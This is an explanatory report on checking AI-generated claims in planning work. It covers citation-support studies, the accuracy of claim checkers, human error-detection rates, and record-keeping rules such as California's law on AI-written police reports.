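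### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

Software can check whether a source exists by opening a link, looking up a title in a catalogue, or searching a document for a quotation, none of which requires interpreting the text. It still makes mistakes, as the tests of automatic reference checkers showed, but a person can usually confirm quickly whether the source exists. Most of the difficulty is in checking whether the source supports the claim, which requires comparing the meaning of two texts.

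Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured both in reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research questions. Their software opened every cited link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Six of the models had these results:

| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Pages that supported the facts |
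|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a few links would have found working pages about the right subject and could easily have concluded that the report was well sourced.

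More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice per question, the pages it cited supported its claims 79% of the time. With a limit of 150 uses, that figure dropped to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

The method may overcount failures. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark gave much higher figures for citation accuracy, with 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. All these models now have successors, so the gap between working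 links and supported facts is more informative than any one percentage.

### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support a text:

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant's briefing on the river town has 12 statements, two of which are introductory remarks that need no source. Of the other ten, seven have citations and three have none. The citations fully support five of the seven, so recall is 5/10, or 50%. Six of the eight citations support their statements, so precision is 6/8, or 75%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. An office that looks only at precision will therefore miss claims without a source.

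Definitions of citation recall and precision vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs an AI judge to give an uncited claim a recall score of zero if it needs a citation, but to count a citation as relevant even if it supports only some of the statement's key points. Counting partial support gives a higher precision figure than requiring full support would.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured recall in three open-source research assistants, each made up of several AI agents that pass notes to one another. On 20 research tasks, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. In a larger test, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%, so most of the citations it gave were good, but many statements had inadequate citations or none.

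The researchers also traced where errors began. Agents that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples, while the AI-Q agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62%. A planner can therefore ask for a separate summary of each document and keep the summaries beside the combined version. The automatic verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts in 76% of 50 test sentences, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones. The researchers left out tables, which contain many of the facts in plans.

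AI summaries in ordinary search results have the same weakness. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected the AI Overviews that Google displayed for 3,611 health questions (*Does the Citation Matter?*). A checking program called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. After correcting for the program's errors, the researchers estimated the true share at 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as failures lowers the share of factual statements supported by a cited source to about 40%, even leaving out the statements that HallOumi could not settle because a cited page was unreadable.

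The Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate by doctors' criteria. A statement can be true even if its citation is bad, and a well-cited statement can repeat a mistake in its source. Support is still worth checking because a planner needs to know where a fact came from, but the source's accuracy needs checking too.

### How accurate the checkers are

The main public test of claim checkers, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims that people have compared with supplied documents. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems scored between 78% and 80% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three AI models from different companies, scored 79.5%, level with the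 best single model. They sell it but have released its verdict on every claim so that others can recalculate the score.

The average hides the tradeoff between missing unsupported claims and flagging supported ones. GauntletScore detected 77% of unsupported claims with a false alarm rate of 18%, while one of its component models, used alone, detected 67% with a false alarm rate of 11%. The combined system caught more unsupported claims largely because it was stricter.

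Its results on summaries of news articles are the most relevant to staff work, because those summaries were mostly right with a single wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the component model caught 21. Across the whole test, a rule that compared numbers in the claim with numbers in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

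Smaller tests had similar results. Two annotators with legal training reviewed 148 statements that Qian and colleagues' checker had judged. The checker had flagged 88% of the statements with inadequate support, and 80% of its flags were correct. Its classification of the problems agreed only weakly with the annotators'. Agnoli's team reviewed 100 statements by hand and found that HallOumi had caught 30 of 33 unsupported statements but had also flagged 16 of 67 supported ones, a false alarm rate of 24%.

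Strong models can also be too cautious. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 evidence that contradicted 1,390 false news claims. The model marked 83% of them as false, and nearly all its errors came from excessive caution. This would matter little to an office that flags claims marked "unsure", but an office that passes them would let through about one in six of these false claims.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

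How useful a flag is depends on what share of the claims are false. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker is right about nearly 90% of the claims, but only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are on false claims. True claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the true claims produces 95 flags, while catching four fifths of the false claims produces 40.

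The flags are still worth following up. Checking the 135 flagged claims at 15 minutes each takes about 34 hours, compared with 250 hours for the whole plan, and could find 40 false claims. A random sample of 135 claims would include about seven false ones.

Of the 865 claims that passed, ten are false. That is about 1.2%, down from 5% before the software ran. In the formula for deciding whether a check is worthwhile, p is now about 30% for a flagged claim and 1.2% for one that passed. If a person would detect an error nine times in ten, a 15-minute check of a flagged claim is worthwhile when an error would waste more than about one staff-hour. For a claim that passed, the error would have to waste more than about 24 staff-hours. Any claim on which a life depends needs a check whether or not the software flagged it.

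The same software gives very different results when the share of false claims changes. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, 160 of its 240 flags would be right, but it would miss 40 false claims. If only 10 were false, it would flag about 107 claims and be right about 8 of them. The share of false claims also varies between assistants. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models of four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising a supplied document.

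The rates in the example are better than those in the large public test. With GauntletScore's rates, and treating every unsupported claim as false, the plan would get about 211 flags, 39 of them correct, and 11 false claims would pass. With the component model's rates, it would get about 137 flags, 33 of them correct, and 17 false claims would pass. The stricter system finds five or six more false claims but raises about 70 more false alarms, a trade-off that is worthwhile for an evacuation plan but probably not for a newsletter.

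### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A checker can miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and, even after controlling for company, between more accurate models. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted mistakes that it had made itself.

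A second checker adds little if it makes the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss ten of the same 50 false claims, all ten get past both when the misses are identical, compared with an average of two when the misses are independent.

Kim's models answered from memory. A checker given the right passage depends less on its training, but two models can still misread a passage in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability instead of text, as judges of written work. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, although it was a different kind of system from a different company. If a fleet list gives a bus's weight as 12 tonnes without stating that this is the empty weight, the writer and the checker might both take it for the weight of a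 full bus.

Qian and colleagues ran their checker in a separate conversation and hid the writer's reasoning from it. They acknowledge that the writer and checker were still the same model, so the checker would keep any preference that model has for its own output.

Agreement between different models is informative when both have the source. In the GauntletScore test, two models from different companies were both highly confident that the document supported 5,911 of the claims, and they were right about 98.7% of them. Those were only a fifth of all the claims, and probably the easiest. A sensible office would choose a checker from a different company than its assistant, then insert some errors into an old plan and count how many the checker finds.

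### HemingwAI and Army manuals

HemingwAI is a claim checker that the contractor ASRC Federal built for US military use. It can run on a network with no internet connection. Adams and Banerjee (2026) write in *HemingwAI* that the software breaks an answer into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searches a set of reference documents for each one. It then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and links it to the page it used. In one demonstration, an assistant expanded the Army abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the error and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

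The company tested the software on HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 questions and answers labeled to show which answers contain hallucinations. In random runs of 100 examples, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at classifying the answers than Llama 3.2 working alone, a modest baseline because Llama 3.2 is a small language model. The developers had loaded HaluBench's reference passages into HemingwAI, so the test did not measure how the software performs when the right document is missing.

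ASRC Federal's own military experts then tried HemingwAI on Army manuals. Adams and Banerjee report strong agreement between the experts and the software, and less work for analysts, but they do not give the number of questions, the false alarm rate or the time saved. The trial is more useful as a guide to setting up such a system. The first version named the right manual but left users to search several hundred pages, so the developers added links to the exact page. Some manuals were encrypted, and staff had to decrypt them before the software could read them.

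HemingwAI also gives each answer a "confidence score", which is the share of claims for which it found support, not the chance that the answer is right. In one example, it verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8%. The plan could depend on one of the four claims it did not verify.

### Returning stored facts instead of generated text

A team of officers and a professor at the U.S. Army War College (2026) proposes an "axiomatic AI" that would use formal logic to retrieve facts instead of generating them. It would draw on sources the Army already trusts, such as doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and a unit's current picture of the battlefield. Commanders would still make the decisions. The team names Onebrief, a company that makes planning software, as a possible partner for a trial. The proposal is a concept, and the team reports no measurements of its accuracy.

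Such a system should prevent many fabricated claims. A database of football results would have no entry for Maccabi Tel Aviv against West Ham, so the system would have to return nothing. Like the database that Ackermann and Emanuilov proposed, it would depend on people to keep the facts up to date. The War College team also says that layers of policy and security controls block access to much of the data that planners need.

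Someone must also turn a planner's question into the right query. If a planner asks what a bus weighs, the system could correctly return the 12 tonnes on the depot's fleet list, and the planner could still send a 16.5-tonne bus over the bridge. Stored facts work best for items with one clear definition and a named owner, such as the level at which Mill Bridge closes. A plan also contains descriptions, comparisons and inferences that no database holds, and a claim checker or a person would still need to compare these with their sources.

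## How often people detect errors in AI output

Even with good software, a person still decides which claims go into the plan. Kaur and Osei guess that they catch 90% of errors when they carefully compare claims with a primary source. Much AI output probably gets only a quick read from someone who may open a link or two, and people who check that way catch far fewer errors. In an experiment, 308 people checking this way rejected between one in six and one in three of an assistant's wrong answers, depending on what came with the answer.

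Figures on checking are easy to misread because researchers measure three different things. Some ask people whether they check, some record whether people open a source, and some give people answers with known errors and count how many they catch. Suppose Kaur gives Osei a 40-claim draft containing five deliberate errors. Osei opens sources for ten claims, flags two of the errors, and reports having checked the draft. A survey would count Osei as someone who checks, a study of clicks would record that Osei opened sources for 25% of the claims, and a detection test would record that Osei caught 40% of the errors.

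Only the last figure is a detection rate, which the formula for choosing checks requires. That rate means little without the false alarm rate, because Osei could have caught all five errors by flagging all 40 claims.

### What people say about their checking

Surveys give the most favorable results. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 93% to 100% of students who had used AI, depending on the assignment, reported verifying its output in at least one way. Half of them reported using exactly two methods. Manual reasoning was the most consistently used method, reported by 71% to 82%. It can expose a fault in a computer program but not a wrong weight limit for a small bridge, because 18 tonnes is as plausible as 16.

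In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of the 187 people who used AI assistants said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Many of the selective checkers sensibly looked things up when a mistake would matter. Others waited until an answer seemed odd, and one wrote of following "my gut instinct". People who check only when something seems odd will miss errors that look ordinary, such as an invented match between two real football clubs or a 2014 bridge closure dated to 2021.

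Some participants said they always verified the output, but also that they relied on AI summaries without question. This exception is worrying for planners because so much later work depends on the early summaries.

Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys that are hard to reconcile with their own. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified it. The surveys asked different groups different questions. Someone who only occasionally checks AI output can truthfully claim to verify it, but perhaps not to do so regularly.

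People also can't reliably report the errors they miss. In Ryser's survey, 18% said they had never experienced a hallucination and 14% were unsure. A planner who has never noticed an error may have a very good assistant or may be very bad at spotting errors, and can't tell which from memory alone.

### How often people open a source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to let software record it. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview. People clicked on one of the summary's sources in only about 1% of their visits to those pages.

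They also clicked on ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with a summary compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to other pages. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for search wording and individual habits, but one cannot tell from records like these whether the summaries caused them.

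The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Still, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, reports that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so users usually had something to click on. Many of the searches were presumably for things like opening hours, which hardly anyone would verify. Planners have more reason to check sources, but they may keep the same habits at work.

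People open sources more often when they have a question to answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies of this, both from the summer of 2024. In the larger one, 308 US adults each answered eight questions with help from an assistant, which gave them three clickable sources for four of the questions. They opened at least one source in 26% of those cases, but 189 of them never opened any, while 45 opened one every time. If an office has the same split, choosing who reads the output could matter more than telling people to check it.

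In the smaller study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call. When ChatGPT gave them sources, they opened the sources 64% of the time. The researchers warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave, and the studies also used different tasks, so the gap between 26% and 64% is only a hint that people check more when someone is watching.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

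The larger study also measured error detection. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and they made the assistant wrong half the time without telling participants. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but could not search the web.

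Because each question had only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. The results therefore convert directly into detection rates and false alarm rates:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
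| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When the assistant gave no sources, people rejected its right answers more often than its wrong ones. This was partly because of the questions chosen, as the truth was often surprising and the wrong answer sounded more likely. Explanations made people more confident, and made them agree with the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong. People caught the most errors when they had sources but no explanation.

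People who opened at least one source rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers and 18.3% of the right ones. When people had sources but didn't open any, they rejected 24.2% of the wrong answers and 25.2% of the right ones, so they were about as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one.

Suppose a reader with those rates reads a 40-claim draft containing two false claims, without opening any sources. The reader will flag about ten claims and has a 57% chance of missing both false ones, about the same as with the random sample of ten claims described earlier. If the reader opens a source for every claim and does as well as the people in the experiment who did this, the chance of missing both falls to 40%.

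People in the experiment who opened the sources still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. The study does not show why, but some may have glanced at the page without finding the sentence that settled the question. The benefit of opening a source is also uncertain, because participants chose whether to do it, and those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

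Some errors could be spotted without checking a source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People rejected only 30% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 17% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Planners can look for such conflicts, for example by comparing the 61 residents of Weir House with the 50 beds at Northfield School.

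The people on the video calls did little better. They accepted nine of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.2 out of 7, slightly higher than in the right answers they accepted. They then repeated the questions with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. With so few people, these figures are only illustrative, but they are another reason not to rely on questioning the assistant.

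In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people each judged 120 items, some of them hallucinated, while researchers recorded their brain signals. They were right about 84% of the time, but that figure combines true and false items. If half the items were false, someone with 101 right answers could have caught anywhere from 68% of the false ones to all of them. People who judge one item after another are probably more alert to errors than people reading a plan. The participants did slightly worse on false attributes than on false relations, and attributes, such as a bus's weight or a school's number of beds, are common in plans.

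### Experts and invented citations

The participants in these experiments mostly knew little about the subjects. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, instead had scientists judge answers about their own papers. The team first drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 answers to questions about papers by two of its members. It then recruited ten other experts at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each expert chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them, which an AI system answered using the papers.

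In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers and commented freely, then went through questions based on the team's list. The table shows how many of the ten experts noted some of the errors at each stage.

| Kind of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
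| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts could tell without help when an answer got their work wrong, but they rarely noticed invented citations. Without the list, only one expert did, after coming across errors in their own name. With the list, the number who found invented citation details rose sharply, to eight according to the researchers' table or five according to the accompanying text.

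Authors can recognize a wrong result from memory, but they are unlikely to remember a journal article's identification number. Confirming a citation error takes no expertise, however. In the first phase, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. An office could have its specialists check the substance and someone else look up every reference.

The study is weaker evidence for the list than the table suggests. Experts always read the answers without the list first, and no comparison group read them twice without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading. The researchers also don't report how many invented citations the answers contained, so readers can't calculate the detection rate or how often the list led experts to flag something correct. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, and a current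 one would make fewer errors. But the finding that experts overlook citation details probably doesn't depend much on the model. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most fabricated references in biology preprints were still there after journal review.

Expertise helps most in detecting what an answer leaves out. In one case, an AI system was asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting them into service. It described one test accurately but omitted an earlier series that had produced most of the engineers' findings. A specialist in language models noted only that the answer lacked important detail, while an expert on the microphones knew which tests were missing and why they mattered.

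Another expert asked how manufacturers make an optical component and instead got a mostly accurate account of its properties and uses. A claim register would catch neither problem, because a checker can confirm every claim in an answer without noticing that it fails to answer the question. If Kaur asks when Mill Bridge closes and the assistant explains how to close it, somebody has to notice that the closing time is missing.

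### Soldiers working against the clock

Time pressure makes careful checking harder, but it also limits what people can do without AI. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested this with 29 soldiers, most of them on an intelligence course at the German armed forces' university in Munich. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had software that could answer questions with references, summarise articles, and label names and places. The other 15 had only a keyword search.

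Seven experienced analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and the researchers used their answers as the standard for marking. The group with AI averaged 18.2 points and the group without it averaged 11.5. The AI group did better mainly on questions with short, factual answers, and the groups did not clearly differ on questions that required an argument. The AI group also came closer to the experts when estimating how likely various statements were to be true. Its members were no more confident in their judgements than those in the other group.

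This is good evidence that AI can help analysts who have very little time, although the groups were small and one author works for the AI company Aleph Alpha. It is not evidence that the soldiers caught the software's errors, because the researchers planted no false answers and did not count how many mistakes the soldiers accepted. A group using the software can produce better work overall and still pass on some false claims, because without it, a group with a 30-minute limit would often leave a blank or make a hurried guess.

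The soldiers did notice one kind of error, which was that the labelling function sometimes marked people as places. Three participants said they had meant to use the function but gave up for reasons like this. Mislabelling is obvious on the screen, unlike a false sentence in a fluent summary, which looks like the other sentences around it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly argues that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods, which makes automation bias a bigger concern than excessive distrust. It suggests that military officers may be especially prone to this bias because they have to decide quickly and many lack technical training in AI. This hypothesis is reasonable, and both reasons could also apply in a police control room. But staff training may also reduce the bias, as it seems to have done for the section chiefs at Fort Polk who refused to treat AI drafts as validated.

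### What helps and hinders detection

The NASA study suggests giving checkers a list of specific errors to look for. A planning office could base its list on errors that have already occurred, including wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, figures attached to the wrong city, and a single incident reported as several. People with a list may look only for what is on it, so it is better for them to read the draft without it first. In the NASA study, this first reading exposed some errors that the list did not cover, such as invented equations.

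Checkers can also commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that measures of this general kind, which interrupt quick agreement, can reduce overreliance on AI. A planner can do this by reading the source first. Osei could open the depot's records, write down what a full bus weighs, and then look at the figure in the draft. If Osei reads "12 tonnes" in the draft first and then finds the same figure on the fleet list, Osei could easily stop there without asking whether it is the weight of an empty bus. Guessing the weight before reading the draft would help much less, unless Osei knows something about buses.

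Making people answerable for their checks may help too. People opened sources more often on the video calls, which is consistent with this, but being watched for an hour is different from signing a register. It also matters what staff are answerable for, because a checker who is blamed for missed errors but not for delays has a reason to flag almost everything. Asking for the page and the exact words that support a claim is better than asking for a signature, because the checker can't supply them without opening the source.

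A polished draft may discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI model to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an output such as a document, program or interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in those conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

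These differences are small and have other possible explanations. Users may have tested the program or shown the document to a colleague, neither of which would appear in the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. Even so, the pattern is a reason for planners to check facts while they are still rough notes. Once an assistant has put them into the Army's format for orders, they look finished, as the analyst's report on the Chinese ship apparently did.

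A long run of correct answers has a similar effect on some people. One participant in Ryser's survey put their trust in ChatGPT at 90–95% because its answers were usually very good. A good track record is a fair basis for judging an assistant in general, but it can leave a checker unprepared for a false claim. If 2% of claims are false, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 a checker looks up are all true. Looking up the 31st may then feel like a waste of time, although it is just as likely to be false as the first.

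In the experiment with 308 people, participants took an average of 2.1 minutes per question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had sources but didn't open them. At an extra minute per claim, checking 40 claims would add 40 minutes, even when the sources are web pages that open with one click. When there isn't enough time to check everything, it is better to fully check the claims that would be dangerous if wrong and mark the rest as unchecked than to skim the whole draft and call it checked.

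### From the laboratory to the planning office

None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula for a real plan. Most people in the large experiment were answering trivia questions they knew little about, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. Planners know their own area, can call the bridge engineer, and may have to live with the consequences of a mistake, so they should catch more substantive errors than the participants did.

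Other differences make planners' task harder. Half of the assistant's answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas a plan might have one false claim in 20 or 50, and people tend to be less watchful when errors are rare. People in the experiment also saw one answer at a time with good sources attached, while planners have a page full of claims and some of the sources are out of date, secret or missing.

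The German experiment is the closest to staff work in its participants and task, but it did not measure detection. The NASA study is the closest in expertise, but its experts had two hours and weren't also running an operation. It seems likely that people in a headquarters will also judge claims better with the source open and miss kinds of error they aren't looking for, but each office would have to measure how large these effects are.

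An office could measure how often its staff detect errors by using an old plan whose facts it has already verified. Someone who won't take part in the test inserts 20 errors of different kinds, and staff check the plan in the time they would normally have. They should know that the office runs such tests, but not which errors to expect. The organiser records how many of the errors they flag, how many correct claims they flag, and which sources they open. Afterwards, the organiser deletes every copy of the altered plan, so that nobody acts on it and no AI assistant retrieves it later.

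Suppose the staff catch nine of the 20 errors, or 45%. With so few errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 66%, so a small change in the next test would be little evidence that their detection had changed. The results for each kind of error may be more useful. If they caught eight of the ten wrong names and times but only one of the ten outdated figures, their rates would be 80% and 10%, both far from the overall 45%.

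Kaur earlier estimated that checking the number of beds at the school would save an average of 5.4 staff-hours, assuming a detection rate of 0.9. If staff check the number only against the shelter list and catch one outdated figure in ten, the check saves 0.6 hours. Telephoning the school takes no longer than checking the list and would recover most of the lost savings.

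## Keeping a record of what the assistant produced and what was checked

When a false claim gets past every check, someone has to find out where it came from and which other documents repeat it. They need the claim register, but because it starts from the finished draft, they also need a log of what the planner asked, which passages the software gave the model, and what the model wrote.

The software has to save the log when it answers, because nobody can reconstruct it later by repeating the question. The same request can produce different text the next day, and the developer may have replaced the model.

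### Tracing one sentence

In the river town, the bus company receives its order for the evacuation. One sentence reads: "The 2021 flood closed Mill Bridge for three days, so drivers should pack for three nights." The depot manager telephones Kaur, because buses crossed the bridge throughout that flood. After the sentence is a tag, "[AI 0417]", which is the number of this record:

| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
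|---|---|---|
| User and time | Reid, 8 September, 10:42 | Whom to ask, and which documents existed at the time |
| Assistant | County assistant, model version 3.2, searching the flood files only | Which other answers came from the same version and settings |
| Prompt | "In one sentence, what did past floods do to Mill Bridge and Weir House?" | Whether the request contained the error |
| Retrieved passages | 2014 incident report, page 3: the bridge closed for three days. 2021 incident report, page 2: Weir House lost power | Whether a source was wrong or the model misused it |
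| Output | "The 2021 flood closed Mill Bridge for three days and cut off power to Weir House." | Whether the error was there before anyone edited the text |
| Later edits | Reid, 9 September: deleted the power cut. Kaur, 10 September: added the instruction to drivers | Whether a person introduced the error |
| Claim register | Claim: "The 2021 flood closed Mill Bridge for three days." Check: searched the flood files for "three days". Result: true. Checker: Reid | Why the check missed the error |

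Kaur works backwards from the order. Neither edit changed the year or the length of the closure, and the false statement was already in the assistant's output. The prompt did not mention a year, and both retrieved passages are correct. The model therefore created the error by moving the 2014 closure to 2021. The register shows that nobody caught it because Reid found the words "three days" in the files but did not look at the date of the report.

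Without the retrieved passages, Kaur might have blamed the 2021 incident report. If the software had saved neither the output nor the edits, Kaur could not have told whether the assistant or Reid had changed the year.

Kaur then looks for other copies. A search for the tag finds the sentence in the shelter's supply list, and a search for "three days" finds it in a briefing where someone had deleted the tag. Neither search finds the fire service's plan, which mentions "a 72-hour closure in 2021". Kaur finds that one only by calling everyone who received the county's plan, so the office also needs a list of recipients.

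The record can also help establish who knew about a problem. If the depot manager had raised the problem a week earlier, a dated note in the register would show who received the warning and what they did about it. West Midlands Police had no such record when its chief constable denied that the force had used AI. However, a log showing that someone's account opened a document doesn't prove that the person read it.

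### Marks that survive copying

Readers can't reliably recognise text that came from an assistant. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 92 senior US police officers 80 police reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One, a program that writes reports from body-camera audio. The reviewers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, yet they identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance, according to a summary by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such software. They also rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, but that result is more tentative (p = 0.038) because the researchers tested several qualities and found no reliable difference in overall quality.

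A label in a file's properties is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into another document. Some developers can build a statistical pattern into a model's choice of words. The pattern survives copying, but editing weakens it, and a single sentence is usually too short to carry it. A visible tag is cruder but works better for planners, because it is copied along with the sentence and points to a particular record. Anyone can delete the tag, so the office needs a rule that it stays in place even after a person has verified the claim, since it shows where the sentence came from rather than whether it is true.

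A visible disclosure on each AI-assisted report makes those reports easier to find later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked US police agencies for reports written with Draft One (EFF, 2025). The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put a disclosure at the bottom of each one, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they could not produce a list. If Draft One had been found to make a particular kind of mistake, Palm Beach could have retrieved the affected reports, while Lafayette would have had to look through the activity logs of individual officers or reports.

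When someone copies a sentence from the middle of a report, they leave behind the disclosure at the bottom. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026), from Axon, which sells the program, explains that users can delete an automatic header or footer. They can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software prompts them to sign a statement that they have reviewed it.

### Draft One and California's law

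Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One did not keep the text it generated. Officers edited the draft in a browser window and pasted it into their report, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft.

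That comparison is partly fair, since few people would want every half-finished sentence they write to become evidence. But an officer who writes every draft can explain them all. With Draft One, as EFF points out, a company's software writes one version and an officer writes the next. If a false statement appears in the final report, the officer's memory is the only evidence of whether the software or the officer introduced it.

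California police must now keep records of how they use AI to write reports. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* says that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and describes the state as the first to require police to disclose this use. The law, section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires agencies to have a policy under which every official report written wholly or partly with AI names the program, carries a prescribed disclosure, and is signed by an officer who has reviewed it and verified the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used AI to write the report and any footage used for it. A draft does not count as the officer's statement.

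The California Legislature's record includes an earlier version of the bill that would have required agencies to keep every draft in a readily accessible form. According to the legislature's floor analysis, later amendments narrowed the audit trail. The final law does not require agencies to keep the prompt, the model version or the edits. If an officer generates a second AI draft and uses that one, the agency has to keep only the first.

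EFF warned in July 2025 that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill. Axon has since added a setting to retain original drafts, and in its guide it links the setting to new legislation. The setting is off by default so that agencies can update their policies before the software starts storing drafts. An agency can also set drafts to be deleted along with the footage they came from. Axon warns against this where reports must be kept longer than footage, and in California it could break the law.

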